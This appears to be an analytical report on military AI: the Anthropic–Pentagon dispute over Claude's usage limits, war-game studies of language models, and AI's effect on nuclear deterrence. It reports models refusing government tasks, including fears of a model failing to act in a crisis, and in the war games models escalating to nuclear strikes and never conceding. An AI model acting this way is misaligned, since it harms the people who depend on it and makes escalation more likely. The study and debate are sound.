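American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove all remaining restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful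 uses". Hegseth's January memo then required such a clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Neither would have applied to the Minab strike, in which people approved the target.

"Lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. Under the clause, Claude could control a weapon that chose its own targets if the weapon had passed the department's reviews or received a waiver.

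Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law had a similar gap because Congress had not written it with AI in mind. For example, an agency can lawfully buy some location records from data brokers, and a model could combine millions of them into a profile of each person. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

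Amodei's objection to autonomous warfare was mainly technical. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, he wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given how serious a mistake could be. But Anthropic also told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so better test results might not have ended the dispute.

Michael has since described the refusal more broadly. He said in a November television interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The court's account of the negotiations mentions only the two restrictions.

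### From an ultimatum to a ban

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that the government normally uses for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which implied that the Pentagon needed Claude even though the threatened designation implied that it was too dangerous to use.

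Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, even on civilian work. American forces used Claude in the war with Iran, which began a day later.

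On 2 March, Michael signed the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. The formal determination came on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about draft contract language.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and each went to a different court.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
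|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Who may pose the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Conduct covered** | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes, extracting data or other manipulation |
| **Is a bad motive needed?** | Yes | No |
| **Why the government acted** | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
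| **Result** | Designation and wider bans struck down | Claude stays out of Pentagon systems and defence contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found little evidence for the government's case. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not view the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery, and the government did not rebut this. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings users cannot readily inspect.

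The remaining claim, that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic, rested largely on the company's statements to the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The majority counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as manipulation of the product. It accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports.

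The majority also read the timeline differently from Lin. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. The government acted only when the talks failed. The majority therefore saw no causal link between the company's advocacy and its exclusion, according to an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

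The two courts' views of the technology differ less than their rulings do. Anthropic cannot change a model that the Pentagon has already installed, but it can train the next one differently. Katsas worried that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it. These tests should expose a model that often refuses orders, but they might miss a refusal that occurs only in an unusual crisis.

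The majority's examples of past trouble are weak. It noted that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. The incident that the government cited repeatedly in California involved a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Lin, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

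Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wrote the 2018 law to address hostile or deceptive conduct, and that under the majority's reading any contractor that enforces an unwelcome but lawful restriction could become a national security threat. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the ruling could apply to ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off customers who do not pay.

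Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

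### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is about democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Some critics of the Pentagon's haste, including Khlaaf and West, share this concern about accountability.

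Anthropic replies that it never sought control over operations. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. This is a good answer as long as other suppliers exist. If every leading company imposed the same two limits, refusal would be most effective, but the democratic objection would also be strongest, because the Pentagon could not easily buy elsewhere and the companies together would hold something close to a veto.

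A supplier's power over its model is a more practical concern. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a vital system. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to a limit. If he is right, that arrangement would have been useless to a crew with seconds to stop a missile. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

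But changing suppliers does not remove this kind of risk. Any company that trains a model can build refusals into it, deliberately or not, and the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than its competitors in this respect. If the Pentagon is worried about depending on one vendor, it could keep two models ready for each important task and test both for unexpected refusals.

Anthropic's case about reliability is persuasive for current models but will weaken as they improve. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's position that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which leaves open the possibility that a future model will be. The Pentagon could answer that its own testers should judge when a weapon is ready, and Directive 3000.09 gives them that job. But the supplier's judgement matters more when the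 department is cutting back on testing.

### Which companies took up the work

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected principles similar to Anthropic's, against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility for the use of force. But the contract language OpenAI published allowed use for all lawful purposes. It barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. Because Directive 3000.09 does not generally require human control, the clause adds little to the existing rules.

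OpenAI also kept its own technical safeguards. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the reported "safety layer" in the deal "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won business at his company's expense, but his main point is easy to check against the published terms: a limit that follows Pentagon policy loosens whenever the Pentagon loosens that policy.

In May, seven companies agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. They included OpenAI and Google, which had left Maven eight years earlier. The January memo presumably required all seven to accept the "any lawful use" clause in some form, though some may have negotiated additional wording, as OpenAI did.

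The Pentagon did not stop using Claude immediately. Its chief information officer allowed 180 days to remove the model from all systems, which suggests that replacing it was not easy. By November, Michael said, the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". The government had meanwhile continued to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a model especially good at finding weaknesses in software. Michael described that work as a separate matter.

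### Whether refusal did more than change the supplier

When a supplier refuses and another steps in, the delay can still reduce harm, but a worse replacement can increase it. Suppose a fleet of autonomous drones would carry out 1,000 attacks a month for five years and hit the wrong target in 1 per cent of them, or 600 times. If the best supplier refuses and the programme starts six months late with an equally accurate model, the total falls to 540. If the replacement is wrong 1.2 per cent of the time, the total rises to 648. The delay and the lower accuracy cancel out at an error rate of about 1.1 per cent. These figures leave out any mistakes that human crews would make during the delay.

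No public evidence shows which of these outcomes is closer to what happened. Claude was not known to be controlling any autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, there was no such programme for Anthropic to delay. The refusal mattered more for what the Pentagon might do later, especially because its April targeting doctrine said that completely autonomous systems might become necessary.

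The dispute's clearest effect was on public debate, where it drew attention that the terms of a software contract would hardly have attracted otherwise. Outside groups filed 15 briefs in the appeals case, according to Anthropic's petition as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Almost all of those listed in the court's opinion supported Anthropic, including ones from former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Many of the groups were mainly concerned with free speech or with how the government treats contractors, so they may not all have shared the company's view of autonomous weapons.

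Legislation could restrict the Pentagon more broadly than one supplier can. The Senate committee's draft rules on human supervision of autonomous weapons would apply whoever makes the software, even if all seven of the Pentagon's new suppliers agreed to allow every lawful use. The draft came a few months after the dispute, and the publicity may have helped it, though Congress was already concerned with autonomous weapons before then.

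The punishment may discourage other companies from refusing. Henderson warned that a contractor would now have to choose between accepting the defence secretary's demands and risking the designation. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Even so, it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, the most any company has ever raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company with millions of civilian customers can evidently survive losing the Pentagon's business, but a small drone manufacturer with only one buyer probably could not.

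The danger looks structural under the counterfactual test if the actors are suppliers, because one company's restraint changed little about what the Pentagon could do, while restraint by all of them could have changed a great deal. But unlike rival states, these suppliers share a government. Congress could impose the two limits on every company, and the Pentagon could write them into its contracts, without waiting for China to agree. Fear of China may make American officials less willing to do so, and Google cited international competition as a reason for dropping its pledge. Still, the ban on Anthropic followed a disagreement about who decides how the American military uses a product, and there is no public sign that any particular Chinese weapon prompted it.

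## Rapid escalation and war games played by language models

In its April 2026 doctrine, the Pentagon expects AI to raise the tempo of war, and a rival that wants to keep up will have to automate too. If both sides in a crisis leave their quickest decisions to machines, one mistaken shot could grow into a battle before any official hears of it. Some American writers call fighting at that pace "hyperwar". Chinese scholars write about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control.

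*AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by the think tank CNAS, warns that armed forces could reach that point without wanting to, under the same kind of pressure that led Arland to put its guns on automatic. It adds that this pressure could also affect software that only advises commanders.

Speed would matter less if the machines showed good judgement. A human crew with orders to defend a claim without starting a war can let a stray patrol boat go. In 2021 CNAS thought no AI system could understand such an order. Today's language models can, but it is less clear how they would act on it under pressure.

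### The flash crash

The usual analogy for runaway escalation is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the American market regulators' joint report, a fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to an index of large American companies. The program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

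The exchange's own software then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Their price stopped falling and soon recovered, although some individual shares traded at absurd prices for several more minutes. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of the worst trades, and regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares.

None of the main programs malfunctioned, and each made some sense on its own. In that respect the crash resembles a clash between two automated fleets. But the pause worked because a single exchange could impose it on every trader at once, so nobody lost by stopping. If Arland switched off its guns for five seconds and Besk did not, Arland's ships would be defenceless, and nobody could undo a sinking.

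War also looks safer than the market because ships take hours to arrive and run out of missiles, while a trading program can send thousands of orders a second at almost no cost. The analogy therefore fits best where automated weapons are already within range of each other, or in attacks on computer networks. Rivals can also agree on some rules without a common authority. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in 1972 with the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which was meant to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies.

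### The experiments of 2024

The trading programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules, but language models can weigh threats, promises and reputations. Since 2024, researchers have tested how the models do this by having them play national leaders in war games.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes war games in which eight imaginary nations, all played by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models, all now obsolete, in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each model ten times in each scenario, for 150 games in all. Every day each nation could take up to three of 27 actions, besides sending messages. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, with 12 for non-violent escalation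 and 28 for violence.

All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's escalation score rose most. In the neutral scenario, its daily average per nation went from about 10 to 26, roughly equivalent to going from one non-violent escalation a day to two. About one in 500 of its actions in that scenario was nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions in any scenario, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training took them about 7 per cent of the time.

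Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) added a human comparison in *Human vs. Machine* by asking 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. By the second of two moves, an American autonomous weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models played the same game, 80 times for each set-up.

The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did, but differed on the rest. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels more often than when the briefing omitted them. In the discussions the models simulated, team members hardly ever disagreed. Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the result.

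### Payne's nuclear crises

The best-known recent experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), used newer models and longer games than earlier experiments and allowed more room for deception. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

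On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a hidden number, such as 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game.

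At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones aimed at military targets, in 95 per cent of games. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

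GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four matches against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of its games. When the scenario set a limit of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. Claude did worse with deadlines, winning two of six matches after winning all six open-ended ones. A safety test without a deadline would not have revealed the change in GPT-5.2. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories and higher stakes, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the plot.

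Three games in one scenario, a test of whether each leader would stand by allies, bear directly on structural risk.

| Players | Highest level reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850, a threat to destroy cities | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575, a nuclear strike on a homeland base | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125, a statement that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 40 turns |

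Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the restrained player. Nuclear use occurred in the game with one restrained player but not in the game with two. This is the pattern the counterfactual test checks for, but there was one game of each kind, so it is only an illustration. The games differed only in who was playing, so the situation alone did not determine how far they escalated.

### Whether the rules caused the escalation

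Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Conceding normally lost territory, so the models' refusal to concede may show only that they were trying to win. Another rule gave them a reason to use nuclear weapons early. Until one side had carried out a nuclear strike, a threat against cities counted as 350 points instead of 850. That put it 250 points above all-out conventional war instead of 750, so against a rival fighting such a war it gained a third as much territory as it would have after a strike. The models never saw these numbers, but they saw the outcome of every turn.

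Some of the scenarios also strongly encouraged escalation. In one, the briefing warned of an imminent attack and stated that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini launched a strategic nuclear war by the fourth turn of that scenario, the only time any model chose to do so. The other two strategic wars were accidents. The simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing a nuclear-level move with one up to three steps higher, and this twice turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into an attack on cities.

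A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objected that these accidents, 46 by its count, only ever made matters worse. It also pointed out that no model chose tactical nuclear strikes or anything more severe in more than 11 per cent of its moves, a much less alarming figure than 95 per cent of games. Both figures are accurate, but the share of games matters more if a single nuclear strike is already a catastrophe.

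Payne anticipated part of this criticism, arguing that the rules cannot explain everything because all three models faced the same rules and behaved very differently. That is fair, but it explains the differences between models better than it explains why nearly every game went nuclear.

A small trial supports the critics. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) described a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, to language models that could write any move and set their own goals. The models avoided war, and did so again after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

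League and Dawson, who work at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, played each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which feature mattered. They propose playing a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, changing only the goals and the form of the moves. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

The text that models learn from may also contribute to escalation. Rivera and colleagues suggested that scholars of international relations write more about how wars escalate than about how crises calm down. But they also cite earlier research in which heavy computer automation made nuclear use more likely in war games, long before computers learned from strategic literature. That is some evidence that the games' design is at least part of the cause.

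### Simpler tests from 2026

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used a game with almost no story. Two players repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The players ranked the outcomes in the same order as in Arland and Besk's prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of fielding early. Four models played 20 games in each of four versions.

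| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Ten rounds, announced in advance | 100% |
| Two players who could send messages | 42.5% |

Wars in the basic version nearly always began in the first round. Game theorists know why an announced end makes war more likely. In the tenth and final round, neither player has a future to protect, so both attack. Each can foresee this in round nine and attacks then instead, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. GPT-5.2's behaviour under Payne's deadlines looks similar, although the models may partly be repeating textbook answers. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before.

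The result for messages is more encouraging. The messages bound nobody, and yet they reduced the share of wars by about a third.

In August, researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test with no opponent. It has 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, with different real countries in the role of decision-maker. Eight models answered each of 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

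In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all were threats. Gemini chose actual use most often, at 1.9 per cent, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation. These rates are far lower than Payne's games might suggest, but the tests are not directly comparable, because a model that answers only once never faces a rival's reply or a losing position.

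### Whether simulated states race to arm

Only some of these experiments can show anything about an arms race, because in most of them the players could not build weapons.

| Experiment | Could players build up their forces? | Relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Yes | Military capacity rose with every model in every scenario |
| Lamparth and colleagues | On one side only | Models chose to increase defence production more often than the experts |
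| Payne | No, forces could only shrink | None on arming |
| Chupilkin | No | Models often attacked at once for fear of an attack |
| Jensen and colleagues | Some scenarios asked whether to seek nuclear weapons | None on racing, since no rival could respond |

Rivera and colleagues therefore have the only direct evidence, which they describe as arms-race dynamics. The nations kept arming although they could disarm and gain benefits such as political stability. In one game, GPT-3.5's output gave a neighbour's new nuclear weapons as a reason both to arm and to attack that neighbour. But total forces would also rise if each of the eight nations wanted a bigger army regardless of what the others did. The researchers could have tested this by holding seven nations' forces constant and seeing whether the eighth still armed.

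### From the game to a real crisis

These experiments show what models tend to choose, but they do not test the fear behind hyperwar, that machines would act too fast for the people supervising them. Each turn in the games lasts until every player has moved, however long that takes. Even a pair of simple automatic guns, which do no strategic reasoning, could act too fast for human supervision.

Models' choices also depend heavily on the prompt. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in charge of a state that could destroy its rival without risk of retaliation. Several refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike, but all nine played when the researchers presented it as a move in a board game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. In their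 own test, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. Seven of the eight chose them most often when acting for North Korea.

A model may give different answers to the same question. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same escalation prompt matched only 43 per cent of the time. Some variation was inevitable, because they shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that makes answers vary, but it still matters in practice. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks once will usually get a different answer and never learn that the model sometimes recommends a threat. An officer who does get that recommendation will take it as the model's consistent answer. Asking many times would reveal the variation, but not a bias that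 affects every answer.

War games have no real casualties, which affects how people play as well as how language models do. League and Dawson note that human players also have a strong bias towards action. The fairest comparison is therefore with people playing the same game, as in Lamparth and colleagues' study. Payne had no human players, so his 95 per cent figure has no baseline. Newer versions have since replaced all three models he tested, and models differ so much that it is risky to assume the new ones would behave the same way.

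Most of these models also had more authority than any government is known to have given a model. They made decisions for their states, while systems such as Maven leave the decision to a person. A general could reject a reckless suggestion before it did any harm, but automation bias makes this less likely. A model that drafts the list of options can also influence a decision without recommending anything. If it leaves concessions off the list, a tired official may not think of one.

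Governments could also misuse the games themselves. In Rivera and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 described the consequences of every action, whichever model was playing, and it was among the most escalatory models tested. Rivera and colleagues did not expect this to affect the results much. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, considers this kind of setup a serious weakness, because a model's wording then determines both what a player attempts and what happens next. Matlin would not let war games with language models inform military plans or crisis decisions without a safety case that outsiders can audit. For now, Matlin would use the games to look for faults in the models.

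### Whether machines could steady a crisis

Some of the worst decisions in a crisis come from exhaustion, panic or anger. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines do not tire or seek revenge, according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*. A ship's captain could also be more willing to risk a robot than a sailor to an enemy's first shot, and so have less reason to fire early.

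The argument is stronger for fatigue than for fear, because fatigue in a watch officer has no benefit, while fear can restrain leaders as well as panic them. Payne thinks that intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis, and suggests that models may cross the nuclear threshold easily because they feel no fear.

Better information is probably the most promising benefit. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* explains that restraint becomes harder to encourage when each side knows less about the other's strength and resolve. Software that reads satellite images quickly could show that an alarming troop movement is an exercise. It could also give people more time to decide. If an unidentified aircraft is 12 minutes from a ship and analysts need nine minutes to identify it, the captain has three minutes to decide what to do. Software that did the analysis in one minute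 would leave the captain 11.

However, a navy would have to let the captain keep those extra minutes, and competition gives it a reason to shoot sooner instead. CNAS also points out that AI could make capabilities harder to judge, since more of them would depend on software. Even good information does not always lead to restraint. The United States kept building missiles after it learned in 1961 that it was ahead of the Soviet Union.

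Automation might also deter an attack by removing any doubt about the response. Michael Horowitz imagined the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 with ships programmed to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed the line. Moscow would then have known that crossing the line meant war, and would have had to decide whether to start one. But as the Lowy Institute article explains, the Soviet Union might have thought the program was a bluff, and a fault in the program could have started a war by accident.

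The LessWrong post offers a more cautious idea: a third-party AI system, written into a nuclear treaty, that could veto an escalation but never start one. A mistaken veto could still leave a country unable to respond to a real attack. A rival might also exploit a state it expected to hold back, as GPT-5.2's opponents did in the open-ended games. Each government would therefore have good reason to refuse the veto unless the other also accepted it and both could verify that it worked.

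## Nuclear forces and the pledge of human control

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if no government ever let a machine launch a missile. One nuclear state would only have to fear that a rival's software could help find and destroy its weapons before it could use them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used this as an example of technology changing the situation states face. In their scenario, better collection and processing of data expose missiles, submarines and command centres that used to be safe. Even a government with purely defensive aims then feels pressure to escalate first in a crisis.

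### Why deterrence needs weapons that survive

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Rivals know where missile silos and bomber bases are and can target them in advance, so several nuclear states also put missiles on submarines or on trucks that keep moving. An attacker that cannot find these weapons has to expect devastating retaliation, even if its own strike hits every target.

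Secure forces also give leaders time. Suppose Arland would lose 100 units if Besk struck first. If Besk's submarines are safe, Arland would lose almost as much by striking first, say 95, because the submarines would retaliate. Arland therefore gains from striking first only if it is more than 95 per cent sure that Besk is about to attack. If Arland can find most of the submarines, its loss from striking first might fall to 60, and the threshold would fall to 60 per cent. Besk can do the same sum, so it has more reason to expect an attack. If Besk can find Arland's submarines too, its own threshold also falls.

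### Ten submarines

To disarm a rival, a navy has to find all the rival's submarines at the same time. Suppose the rival has ten at sea, and the navy has the same independent chance of tracking each one at any given moment.

| Chance of tracking each submarine | Chance of tracking all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

At 50 per cent, the navy tracks the whole fleet about 0.1 per cent of the time. Going from 50 to 80 per cent is a great technical achievement but still leaves the fleet fairly secure, and it is the last few percentage points that remove that security. A state watching a rival's sensors improve could therefore feel safe for years and then quickly become vulnerable.

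Small fleets are much more exposed. Britain usually has only one or two of its four missile submarines on patrol, and the rest are easy to find in port. When only one is at sea, an adversary with a 50 per cent chance of tracking it has a 50 per cent chance of locating the whole fleet.

Tracking a submarine is also easier than sinking it. If the navy tracks each submarine with 95 per cent probability and destroys 90 per cent of those it tracks, its chance of destroying all ten is only 21 per cent. A single survivor could carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. Even if the navy tracked each submarine with 99 per cent probability and sank every one it tracked, a president who ordered the attack would be accepting a one in ten chance that at least one survived.

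The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this example. If the navy relies on one method, such as a program that recognises a type of propeller noise, it may find all ten submarines or none. With perfect correlation, a 95 per cent chance of tracking each submarine is also a 95 per cent chance of tracking all ten. That looks better for the attacker than the 60 per cent under independence, but in the other 5 per cent of cases all ten escape. The attacker would also have measured its success in peacetime, and the rival could defeat the method everywhere at once with a decoy or a change of routine saved for a crisis.

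### How far detection has come

No government has publicly shown that it can follow all of a major rival's submarines at once. A navy with that ability would want to hide it, so the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that none can, but the physical obstacles are considerable. A day after contact is lost, a submarine moving quietly at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 180,000 square kilometres, roughly three-quarters of the area of the United Kingdom. Software can pick a faint sound out of the noise of ships and whales, or combine clues from many sensors, but it cannot recover a sound that never reached a microphone.

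Mobile launchers on land are easier to photograph but can hide in tunnels, under nets or among ordinary trucks. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Modern satellites and image recognition would do better, but a launcher can drive 20 kilometres in the half hour after a satellite passes, and poor visibility makes recognition software such as Maven much less accurate.

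SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) accepts that AI improves warning and targeting, but warns that it also introduces vulnerabilities and uncertainty, which could destabilise deterrence and make inadvertent nuclear escalation more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the fear that much more capable AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or create a missile defence that lets nothing through. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome.

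The Cold War partly supports Fearon. The US Navy used microphones on the seabed to track many Soviet submarines. The Soviet Union responded by building quieter submarines and giving them longer-range missiles, so that they could stay in defended waters near home. Its fleet became harder to find, but the changes took years. A sudden advance in software might not give a rival that much time to respond.

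But Rendall and colleagues point out that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis. AI makes such fears hard to settle, since two governments could assess the same software and each conclude that its own side would win.

The danger is largely structural under the counterfactual test. If the United States stopped trying to track Chinese submarines, China could not confirm this and would probably stay nearly as worried. An agreement by both navies to stay out of certain waters would help more, since each could at least look for intruders. But the exposed state can also do a good deal to reduce the danger by itself, as the Soviet Union did.

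Little evidence so far suggests that AI has changed the size of any country's nuclear arsenal. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had about 500 operational warheads, and current estimates are above 600. China may be expanding its arsenal partly because it fears for the survival of its missiles, but it may also want greater status or more leverage over Taiwan. No public evidence links the expansion to tracking software.

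### The Soviet "dead hand"

A state can lose its ability to retaliate even if its missiles survive, because an attack might kill everyone with the authority to launch them. Soviet leaders worried about this in the early 1980s, when American missiles in Europe and on submarines could have reached them within minutes. Their answer was Perimeter, better known as the "dead hand", which entered service in 1985.

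By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system worked in stages. Commanders would switch it on in a crisis. It would then check whether it could still communicate with the leadership and whether sensors had picked up the shaking, light and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If the leadership had gone silent and the sensors indicated an attack, launch authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version without the officers, but the military rejected it.

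The system was meant to reduce the pressure to launch quickly. A leader who believes that retaliation will happen anyway can wait to see whether the first report of incoming missiles is false. But the system could have turned a mistake into a nuclear war. Requiring several signs of attack reduces that danger only if the signs are unlikely to be false at the same time, and a large earthquake near a command centre could both set off the seismic sensors and cut communications. The system could reassure Soviet leaders, but it could not deter American leaders because Moscow kept it secret.

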